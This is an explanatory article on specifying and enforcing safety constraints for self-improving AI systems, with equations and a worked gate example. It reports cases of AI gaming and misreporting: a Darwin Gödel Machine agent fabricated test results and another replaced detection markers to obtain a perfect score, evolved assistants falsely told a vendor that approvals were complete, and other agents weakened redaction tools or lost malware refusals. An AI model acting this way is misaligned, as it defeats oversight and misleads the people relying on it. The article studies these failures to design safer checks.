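# Formal specification of safety constraints for self-improving AI systems

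## What is a self-improving AI system, and what would its safety specification say?

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself or to the version that will replace it, tests them, and installs the ones that do well. It may change its instructions, its tools, the code around the underlying model, or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers usually test such changes with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Another kind of test uses a behavioural specification, a written statement, in ordinary or formal language, of what the system must and must not do. A proposed change either meets the specification or fails it. Engineers have long checked ordinary programs against specifications, but a program that keeps rewriting itself is harder to check because each check covers only one version and the program may have written the change itself. The practical question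 is whether a specification can stop a change that scores well but violates a safety constraint.

### The improvement loop

The version now in use is the incumbent. A proposer, often the incumbent itself, writes a candidate, which is a modified version that may replace the incumbent. The process scores the candidate on a fitness measure, usually a benchmark result, and then keeps or discards it. A candidate that is kept becomes the incumbent and starts proposing changes of its own. This last step separates self-improvement from frequent software updates. A change that makes the system a better programmer also makes it better at writing the next change, and a flaw that slips in affects the next change too.

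The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) runs this loop on a coding agent. It started with one deliberately simple agent, which consisted of a frozen language model (one whose weights never change) and a small Python codebase that gave the model a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The DGM is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, but it relies on test results instead of proofs.

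Where the plain loop has a single incumbent, the DGM keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced, and any agent in it with a less than perfect score may become the parent of the next candidate. The chance of selection is proportional to a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's benchmark score as a fraction and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05, and the stronger agent sinks to that same level once it has nine working children. So the search favours good agents without ever quite abandoning weak ones.

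After the DGM picks a parent, a separate model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then writes up one improvement as a bug report. The parent implements the improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the candidate. The candidate first attempts ten benchmark tasks, to show that it still works at all, and then fifty more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, it attempts another 140 if it solved over 40% of the first sixty and ranks in the archive's top two.

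A candidate enters the archive as long as it compiles and can still edit a codebase. A poor score makes it a less likely parent but does not keep it out. This leniency was deliberate. The lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice produced a child that scored below its parent, at iterations 4 and 56, and a search that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage. The check still excluded many agents, since only 51.3% of those generated on SWE-bench could edit code.

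After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and $22,000, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. When the original agent wrote every modification, so that the proposer never improved, the SWE-bench score still reached 39.0%. It reached 23.0% when the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive. By these results, 19 of the 30 points came without the proposer improving, and keeping an archive mattered more than improving the proposer. The scores are now old, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes SWE-bench as saturated, with models close to the maximum.

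### What the system can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into a foundation model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold, also called the harness, is the software around a model that manages its context, tools, control flow and checks. Ren, Chen and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. A finer division is more useful for someone who has to check the changes.

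Changes to prompts and memory are the easiest case. A reviewer can read what text changed, and the system's tools and permissions stay the same. But the reviewer cannot tell from the new wording how the model will respond to it.

Changes to tools and harness code keep that uncertainty and add to it, because they alter which actions the system can take in the first place. The DGM's best agents gained finer editing tools, repeated attempts at a task, and a step in which another model picked the best attempt. A checker now has to consider every path through the new program as well as the model's use of it. (The ordering is rough at this point. Mathematicians and engineers have good methods for proving things about code, and nothing comparable for the effect of a paragraph of instructions.)

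When a system updates its weights, the checker doesn't even have a readable difference to inspect. An update may change billions of numbers that mean nothing individually, and training that improves one skill can disrupt another. The checker must rely mostly on the system's behaviour on the inputs it tests. Zhang and colleagues left weight updates to future work.

The improvement procedure itself is the hardest case. Unlike a bad prompt, which affects the version that carries it, a bad change to the procedure affects every later candidate, so approving a change means judging versions that do not exist yet. If the procedure includes the scoring or the acceptance check, the system can also edit the test it has to pass. The DGM could not do this, because its archive rules and parent selection lay outside the agent's code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put the part that solves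 tasks and the part that writes modifications into a single editable program, but kept evaluation and, in the main experiments, parent selection fixed. Modification methods that the system developed on paper review and robotics tasks still helped when it moved to grading mathematics solutions. The paper states that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

A rising score is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. An unchanging procedure could raise a score from 20% to 50% if it had 80 tries. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for "recursive". The procedure must update itself, and each updated procedure must produce a better system than the previous one does from the same starting point, with the same experience and budget.

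### How far self-improvement has come

AI now does much of the work of building AI in the large laboratories, but people still control the process. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, uses a taxonomy with three levels of human involvement: people review each update, they oversee an automated process and control what it deploys, or they take no part, in which case the loop is closed. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. It reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human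 intervention, and people still chose the research priorities and decided what to deploy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone and failing 75% of one class of difficult coding tasks. The only substantial outside assessment is by the evaluation group METR. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Globaia's summary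 of the assessment attributes the speed-up mainly to AI helping researchers, and says AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

### Ranking candidates and ruling them out

A fitness measure ranks candidates by score. A specification divides them into permitted and forbidden, without ranking the permitted ones. A loop that uses both discards the forbidden candidates and then picks the highest scorer among the rest.

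A safety constraint is a condition in the specification that must hold however high a candidate scores. Subtracting points for bad behaviour does not guarantee this. If a designer takes ten points off for every system file a candidate damages, a candidate that gains eleven points by damaging one file still comes out a point ahead. The DGM had no safety constraint of this kind in its acceptance rule, and in a side experiment it gamed its own objective.

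The procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate before installation is the gate. Write $\varphi(c)$ for "candidate $c$ meets the condition". A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that breaks the condition, and complete if it never rejects one that meets it:

$$\text{sound: } \mathrm{accept}(c) \Rightarrow \varphi(c) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } \varphi(c) \Rightarrow \mathrm{accept}(c)$$

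Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A gate can be sound by rejecting every candidate, which prevents the system from improving, or complete by accepting every candidate, which provides no protection. Soundness matters more for safety, but people under pressure to make progress tend to loosen a gate that rejects too many good candidates.

Some conditions should hold for the whole life of the system. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves. By induction, every later version satisfies it, even if nobody foresaw what that version would look like. How much damage a mistaken approval does to this guarantee depends on how the gate checks candidates. A gate that examines each candidate from scratch can recover from a mistake on the next round. A gate that checks only whether the change preserves the condition assumes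 that the parent version satisfies it, so one wrong acceptance undermines every later approval in that line.

The DGM already has something close to an invariant, namely that every agent in the archive can edit code. The first agent could, and each later one had to demonstrate it to be admitted. The test probably rejects some working agents, because the underlying model's answers vary and an agent can do badly on its first ten tasks by chance. The condition also protects a capability rather than safety, so it removes useless agents but admits any that are both dangerous and competent.

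### One constraint, written three ways

Take the DGM's file-editing tool, which receives a location and some text and overwrites the file at that location. Zhang and colleagues relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment, to limit the damage an agent could do. A designer who also wanted a constraint on the tool might begin in English:

> The editing tool must not change any file outside the working folder.

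Most people would understand this and some would disagree about the details. Does deleting a file count as changing it? What about a shortcut that sits inside the folder and points to a file elsewhere? An executable test leaves less room for argument:

```python
def test_edit_stays_in_work():
    before = read_all_files_outside("/work")
    edit(path="/work/../etc/hosts", text="changed")
    assert read_all_files_outside("/work") == before
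```

The location in the test appears to be inside the working folder, but the two dots lead back out of it to a system file. The test passes if nothing outside the folder has changed afterwards. It covers only this location, so a tool that blocked this location and no other would pass.

A logical formula can cover them all. Let $W$ be the set of locations in the working folder, and let $F(q)$ be the content of the disk at location $q$, with $F_0$ for the content before the tool runs. For every location $p$ and every text $t$:

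$$\{\,F = F_0 \,\wedge\, \mathrm{NoLinksOut}(W)\,\}\;\;\mathrm{edit}(p,t)\;\;\{\,\forall q \notin W:\; F(q) = F_0(q)\,\}$$

The precondition, in the left-hand braces, requires that before the code runs, the disk is in its starting state and no shortcut in the working folder leads out of it. The postcondition, in the right-hand braces, requires that afterwards every location outside the folder has the content it had before. The whole line means that if the precondition holds and the tool finishes, the postcondition holds. This guarantee does not apply if someone has planted a shortcut that leads out of the folder, so something else has to ensure that no such shortcut exists.

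For a gate's purposes, a condition is formal if a machine can determine whether it holds without anyone interpreting the words. The machine can run the test or check a proof of the formula line by line. A gate can require the candidate to come with that proof, which may be far harder to find than to check. A certificate is a proof or body of statistical evidence that a candidate must come with to be accepted.

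The constraint is still flawed. It covers only the editor, but the DGM's first agent also had a shell, so the agent could satisfy the formula and still overwrite the same system file with a shell command. Extending the constraint to the shell would make it too strict. The DGM's agents could use the shell to install software packages, which normally writes files outside the working folder, so the wider constraint would reject an agent for doing routine work. Checking the formula more carefully will not reveal either mistake, because both are mismatches between the formula and what its writer wanted.

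## Why is a high score not enough to accept a modification?

A benchmark score can fail to reflect what its designer wanted, just as the file-editing constraint did. Self-improvement makes this mismatch more harmful because the system keeps whatever scores well. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record of it. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and uses it again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the bypass too.

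An unsafe candidate can get a high score for three reasons. It may game the score, the score may leave out the safety property, or the harm may appear only when its change is combined with another. A specification can help in each case, but what it has to cover differs.

### Gaming the score

The DGM's side experiment is a clear case of gaming. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model underlying the agents, sometimes wrote out a command and a result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds that the invented log became part of the agent's later input, so the agent wrongly concluded that its code had passed the tests.

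Zhang and colleagues had the DGM try to fix this fault. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding imitations and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools in every model call. Its score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

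Over 150 iterations, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a differently structured record, so the detector would find nothing even if the model kept inventing tool calls. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for routine cleanup. The loop rewards such a change whether or not the model had anything like an intention to cheat.

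The researchers caught it because the DGM's archive records every modification and its parent, so they could read the change behind the perfect score. They had also hidden the detection code from the agents, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

The agent's instructions had told it not to change the markers. The designers had already written a suitable constraint, in English, and nothing enforced it. A gate could have compared the marker code in parent and candidate and rejected any difference, which is an easy check for a machine. That closes one loophole, and a candidate might still game the new check. (A theorem discussed later concerns the general problem of a true score that falls while the measured one rises.)

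### Leaving safety out of the score

The DGM's score in that experiment was at least designed to detect the fault. Most self-improvement methods score only how well the system does its tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how such methods affect safety when they change an agent's model weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps that produces an answer).

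To test self-improvement through memory, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts, while the model's weights stayed the same. On a subset of 50 tasks, its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

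AFlow, a method that searches for better workflows, produced a similar result, and the cause is easier to see. Over 20 iterations on a programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looks harmless, generates three answers independently and then chooses among them. The selection step could favour the more detailed answer, which can be the more dangerous one when the request is for malware. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulated message.

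To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues used models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Safety fell in every such model they tested. When they ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested every ten, the decline was gradual. They inspected the problems and solutions from one of these models and found nothing harmful, so a filter for harmful training data would not have prevented the loss. Training the same starting model to imitate the correct solutions reduced safety further, leaving 52.25% of its responses safe, compared with 63.5% under the original method. This shows that the training method matters as well as the data. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to optimise for the task may be the main cause of the decline, but they call the test preliminary.

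Safety can also collapse suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety had collapsed. A gate that inspects only new code would miss this change because it is an entry in the agent's memory.

Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues offered six models outside code with hidden malicious parts, the best model refused 7.3% of the time. These figures show that the models use tools unsafely, but not that they were safer before.

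A specification could catch much of this if it included the right condition. A rule that every candidate must refuse at least 95% of those 160 requests would have rejected the evolved SE-Agent whatever its coding score. A rule that each candidate must be about as safe as its parent could miss a gradual decline. If the rule allowed a drop of one percentage point for noise, the refusal rate could fall twenty points over twenty updates without breaking it. Catching that decline requires comparing candidates with a fixed standard.

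Attempts to repair the damage afterwards helped, but neither system returned to its original level of safety. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate to 66.9% without reducing its performance on the 50 coding tasks. Safety training on 1,000 examples raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### Telling evolution from chance

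Agents built on language models behave differently from run to run, so comparing averages from before and after an update cannot show whether the update caused a particular failure. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) is a benchmark designed to separate failures caused by updates from those caused by this variation. Its agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent can change one part of its harness: its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. It first does five ordinary tasks, during which it may update itself in response to feedback. The researchers then switch updating off and give it five safety tests, all of which it can complete safely.

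Each evolving agent has a twin that cannot update itself. A failure counts only if the evolved agent breaks the safety condition, its twin passes the same test, and a judge model gives at least 4 out of 5 when rating whether the failure traces back to an earlier update. In one case, an agent had written itself a rule to assume the standard delegation thresholds when approval was needed. Later, the user asked it to tell a vendor's coordinator that a record was still pending. The agent wrote a message saying that internal approvals were complete and that Finance and Legal had cleared the matter.

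Across three models and 720 safety tests, the evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks and their twins 35.7%. The evolved agents had 316 attributed failures and the twins had none. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers' software rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent would fail and the twin would pass. Some of the published tests put heavy pressure on the agent, including one that explicitly calls for insurance numbers and banking details in a casual note about dinner.

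A better comparison covers all 3,435 versions of the tests that the search tried. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of them (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the evolved agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. If evolution made no difference, those two numbers should be about equal, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap probably still overstates the usual effect of evolution, since the search favoured tests on which the two agents' results differed. The design also allows a failure to be attributed only to the evolution process as a whole. As Das and colleagues note, attributing it to one update would require a twin that differs only in that update.

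Tools and skills had the highest attributed failure rate, at 56%, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. One agent changed a tool that hid sensitive details by default so that it hid them only when the caller asked. A specification could easily forbid that change, but a rule about which facts are appropriate to share with which recipient would be much harder to write.

### Changes that are safe alone

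Sometimes updates are unsafe only in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose rules let an authorised group use certain bank accounts. One update to its prompt adds Bob to the group, and another to its memory adds an account to the list. Bob can get into that account only after both updates, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list.

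To find real cases, Zhang, Liu and colleagues took updates that published self-improvement methods had produced, without an attacker, for different parts of a harness. They ran each request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept only cases where the first three runs were safe and the agent still did its job with either update alone. They counted a failure when the combined run broke a safety condition and the record of the run showed that the combination caused the violation.

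They found 43 such failures on three benchmarks, at widely varying rates: 22 of 157 eligible cases on AgentDojo, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. They also found 18 failures that needed three updates, even though each update and each pair was safe. The researchers say they are not estimating how common the problem is in deployed systems. The AgentDojo cases come from 60 variants of one refund calculation and a pool of eleven updates, so they are far from independent.

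Whether a specification catches a harmful combination of updates depends on what the gate applies it to. Suppose the constraint is that only people on an approved list can use an account. Bob is not on the list, and two updates together give him access, though neither does alone. A gate that checks each update against the original system accepts both. A gate that checks the second update on top of the first can detect the problem if it examines the permissions themselves. If it relies on trial runs, it may still miss the problem because no trial involves both Bob and the account. An existing method that re-evaluates the whole harness at each update left 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures in place.

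Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If a harness has three kinds of component and $n$ stored versions of each, the number of combinations across components is

$$3n^2 + n^3$$

which is 1,300 when $n$ is ten. One more version of any component adds another 120. An alternative is to check actions as they happen. Checking every action before it took effect left one AgentDojo failure and added 104 seconds per task. The researchers' own monitor checks only when updates that might interact are active together. It left two failures and added about 33 seconds. Monitoring of this kind protects a system after installation, so it supplements the gate and cannot replace it.

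### When selection makes a system safer

These studies were designed to find failures, so their figures should not be read as rates to expect in ordinary use. In one of the misevolution tests, Shao and colleagues wrote the agents' past experiences by hand and checked whether the agents would follow whatever had earned good feedback, even against the user's interests. Without these memories, no model did. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39 unsafe responses out of 40 in one run and GPT-5 gave 14, so the size of the effect also depends heavily on the model.

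Zhang and colleagues monitored the DGM's code changes, which were mostly about coding ability, and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This finding rests on their own review because the coding benchmarks did not measure safety.

The best contrary evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, among them deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents were improving other models and not themselves, but the loop of proposing, scoring and selecting is the same. Here the score measured safety. For each safety benchmark $b$, it used the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

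$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{\mathrm{optimum}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieves 80% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. Any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability was disqualified, whatever its safety score. This setup used safety as the fitness measure and capability as the constraint, whereas a self-improving system would normally need to optimize capability with safety as the constraint.

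The best methods' share of the possible improvement ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal). For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. That did not happen reliably when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, which suggests that it matters to score methods on several. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

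Cheating occurred here too, in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, even though a monitor had to approve each method's code before it ran. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that such agents cannot work on a fault that has no benchmark. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. In the Absolute Zero models, such training on ordinary coding problems was enough to erode safety.

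## How does a specification reject a candidate that scores well?

A gate can reject a high scorer because the loop compares scores only among candidates that meet every safety constraint. Let $C$ be the candidates in one round, $c_0$ the incumbent, $f$ the fitness measure and $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_m$ the safety constraints. The version to install is

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c\,\in\,C\cup\{c_0\}} f(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi_1(c)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_m(c)$$

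The pool includes the incumbent so that the system stays unchanged if every candidate fails. Gong and colleagues compare this to constraint handling in evolutionary optimisation, which searches by varying and selecting candidate solutions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates a candidate's estimated usefulness from its authorisation, since success is "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse".

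### A worked example

Suppose the only constraint is that the system must keep its audit log, a record of everything it does. One round produces three candidates:

| Version | Score | Audit-log check |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.50 | passes |
| A | 0.62 | fails, because A disables the log |
| B | 0.57 | passes |
| C | 0.60 | does not finish |

A loop that selects candidates by score alone installs candidate A. With a gate that accepts only candidates that satisfy the specification, it installs B instead, which scores 0.05 lower.

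If a penalty $\lambda$ on any candidate that has not passed replaces the gate, A scores $0.62-\lambda$ and C scores $0.60-\lambda$, while B keeps its 0.57. A still wins whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.05. A penalty of 0.06 selects B, as the gate does, but a later candidate with a larger gain could still win. For example, one that scores 0.66 with the log disabled would have 0.60 after the penalty and beat B. On a scale from 0 to 1, a penalty larger than 1 would be safe because no gain could outweigh it, but it would then act as a hard constraint.

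Penalties cause further trouble when designers use them in training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, criticise the common practice of adding a fixed multiple of the restricted quantity to the loss (the number that training tries to reduce). In their simplest example, the loss is $\cos x$ and the restricted quantity is $\sin x$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. If the limit on $\sin x$ is 0.6, the best permitted loss is 0.8. Training with a penalty minimises

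$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

instead. This curve is lowest at one end of the range, whatever the value of $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where the loss is 0 but the restricted quantity is 1, far over the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x=0$, which respects the limit but raises the loss to 1. No value of $c$ gives the best permitted answer. The example depends on the shape of the trade-off, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to the amount by which a solution exceeds its limit.

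Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take repeated training runs. In one case they describe, it took seven to get a network with half its parameters removed. They also point out that lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit visibly relaxes a requirement. That difference matters more when the system does some of the tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for mere preferences, and some self-improvement methods treat safety roughly like a preference. AgentBreeder, for example, selects on capability and safety jointly, according to *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026). A common rule of this kind keeps every candidate that no rival beats on both measures. It would keep A alongside B because A has the higher score.

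### When the check gives no answer

If the gate accepts candidates whose result is unknown, C wins with a score of 0.60, and nobody knows whether it still keeps the log. C may be harmless, but the gate would accept a change that makes the check hang as readily as one that passes it, so over many rounds selection will favour candidates that are hard to check.

Several recent systems use gates with three possible results. In *EPOCH*, a discovery system by Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), a check returns 1, 0 or "unresolved", and only a 1 admits a candidate. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking financial agents, can accept, reject or abstain. It abstains whenever a required check cannot finish and no other check has proved a violation.

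Rejecting candidates when the checker reaches no verdict loses some good ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluates checking programs that language models write. On one coding task, Kimi K3's program judged nine of fifteen results correctly and timed out on the other six, of which five were bad and one was good. Accepting on a timeout would have let in five bad results to keep one good one, though the ratio could easily differ elsewhere.

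A gate should still record "unknown" separately from "failed", because C should get a second run with more time and A should not. Guo and colleagues make this distinction so that a crashed machine does not count as evidence against a candidate. But the "unknown" category has to stay narrow. Under the definition in *Bounded Loops* (2026), a gate may report that it cannot judge only if someone invoked it wrongly or a reference file is missing. An empty submission counts as a failure, because otherwise a candidate that deleted its audit log could get "nothing to check" instead of a rejection.

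### Checking before or after scoring

If checking and scoring both give fixed results, their order does not change which candidate wins, but it does change how much computation the loop needs. In the example, a loop that checks first runs three checks and scores only B. A loop that scores first runs the benchmark three times, then checks candidates from the highest score down until one passes. That also takes three checks here, but it would take only one if the best scorer were acceptable. It usually makes sense to run the step that takes less computation first.

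Safety is another reason to check a candidate before scoring it. Scoring runs the candidate, so one that deletes files will delete them during the benchmark. A gate can inspect the code before it runs, but checking behaviour also requires running the candidate, so the loop still needs a sandbox.

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, arranged their gate in four stages. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm and writes guidance for its own future tasks. The surrounding software first checks each proposal against fixed rules, which forbid, for example, bypassing safety checks. A separate review follows, then a replay of the original task, and finally a comparison on tasks that the proposal has not seen. A proposal $u$ must pass all four:

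$$\mathrm{Promote}(u)=D(u)\wedge Q(u)\wedge R(u)\wedge H(u)$$

None of the proposed updates passed the gate. One set of instructions, extracted from a successful run, reduced successes from 4 in 30 to 1 in 30. Two other proposals failed at the replay, which made the final comparison unnecessary. The gate kept useless updates out, but the experiment cannot show whether it would have accepted a good one, because the agent apparently never wrote one.

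Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, test a single candidate harness $H'$ against its parent $H$ on the same tasks. They accept it if

$$J(H')\ge J(H)+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad G(H',H)=1$$

and otherwise keep the parent. $J$ is an average reward that covers safety and usefulness, and $\delta$ is the smallest gain worth accepting. $G$ is a separate check that rejects any candidate that has become less safe, less useful on ordinary tasks or worse at carrying out its steps. So a large gain in $J$ cannot make up for a loss that $G$ detects.

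The skills that emerged from this process cut the harm score of Qwen3.5-4B, whose weights were frozen, from 56.45 to 16.80 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests. Its score on the benchmark's harmless tasks also fell, from 83.09 to 77.46, although $G$ exists to prevent such losses. $G$ compares results only on the developers' internal tasks, so it can't detect a loss that shows up only elsewhere. It also compares each candidate only with its parent, so it can miss a gradual decline.

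### What happens to rejected candidates

A gate controls which candidates the loop may install. Designers choose separately whether a rejected candidate can still be a parent. Under the strictest policy, which researchers in evolutionary optimisation call the "death penalty", the search discards every solution that breaks a constraint. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) notes that the search then gains no information from the discarded solutions and uses many evaluations. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) says the search may also stagnate.

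The policy can lose useful changes in a rejected candidate such as A. If most of A's gain came from a better search strategy, a child of A that restored the log might score 0.61 and pass. The DGM kept low-scoring agents as parents for a similar reason.

If A is kept as a parent, the gate must check each child from scratch, because A does not satisfy the constraint. In a loop like the DGM's, the parent also writes the child, so using A as a parent would mean running a system that has failed a safety check and letting it modify code. It is safer to keep A's code for an accepted version to work from.

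The designer must also decide how much feedback to give the proposer after a rejection. Without feedback, the proposer may repeat the same mistake indefinitely, but if it has the exact details of the check, it can optimize for passing the check instead of satisfying the constraint. Zhang and colleagues hid the DGM's detection code for this reason. Chen, Huai and colleagues generate each proposal without access to the evaluation results. Guo and colleagues allow partial feedback by storing failed attempts in a memory that guides later proposals, but they never store the result of the final replay there.

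*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) enforces constraints mostly through feedback. A model revises its answers to a task over up to 20 cycles. When an answer violates constraints, the software lists them in the next prompt with instructions to fix them, placing more emphasis on ethical constraints than on formatting. The paper calls this feedback "violation penalties", though nothing is deducted from a score. The software stops immediately only if an answer satisfies none of the constraints, so an answer that satisfies four out of five goes on to the next cycle.

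The researchers found no violations in 63 coding tasks or 63 mathematics tasks, but found 170 in 63 truthfulness tasks, 91 of them fabrications. They did not run the same tasks without the feedback, so the model may just have rarely broken the coding and mathematics constraints to begin with. The 170 violations show that asking for a correction does not guarantee one.

### At installation or at each action

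A check at installation can stop a bad candidate before it does anything. But it relies on predicting behaviour from code, proofs or trial runs, and the system will meet situations that none of them covered. A check on each action evaluates the actual action, but it adds work to every step, and the flawed version is already in use by then.

For the audit log, the installation gate could confirm that the candidate still contains the logging code and writes a record in every trial. The action check could refuse any action until its record exists. If the installation gate misses a path that skips logging, the action check will still block the unlogged action. The action check alone is not enough, because it could leave the system with a version that is constantly blocked, and it does not prevent changes that affect later candidates, such as a worse method of proposing them.

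Chen, Huai and colleagues use both. In addition to the four stages for new guidance, their software checks every command to the robot arm before executing it. It allows only one physical action at a time and requires a new observation before the next, so the agent cannot carry out a long plan based on an outdated picture of the scene.

### A model or a program as the checker

A language model can judge candidates against rules written in ordinary English. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor of this kind to Absolute Zero and to R-Zero, another method in which a model trains on problems it sets itself. The supervisor's rule file covers malicious code, wasted resources, reward hacking and faulty reasoning. The supervisor reviews the proposed task, the plan, the reasoning, the output and the test results, and returns "continue" or "retry" with a short comment. Under a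 rule headed "Identify, Don't Teach", it must name the problem without supplying the solution. The software then summarises the comments and adds the summary to the supervised model's instructions for later steps.

The supervisor can catch problems that would be hard to write coded checks for. In one log, it flagged a plan that treated the same function first as returning its input unchanged and then as reversing a list and summing it. But its instructions, such as to be "moderately strict" about plans, leave much to interpretation.

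The supervisor helped to varying degrees. With R-Zero on an 8-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate was 12.8% without supervision, 11.2% with a fixed safety prompt and 7.9% with the supervisor. On a 3-billion-parameter coding model, Absolute Zero training raised the rate from 15.6% to 24.1%, and the supervisor reduced it only to 22.5%. One reason the supervisor could not prevent that rise is that it only advises, so a training update takes effect even if the model has become less safe. A gate that rejected any version with an attack success rate above, say, 16% would have kept the earlier model.

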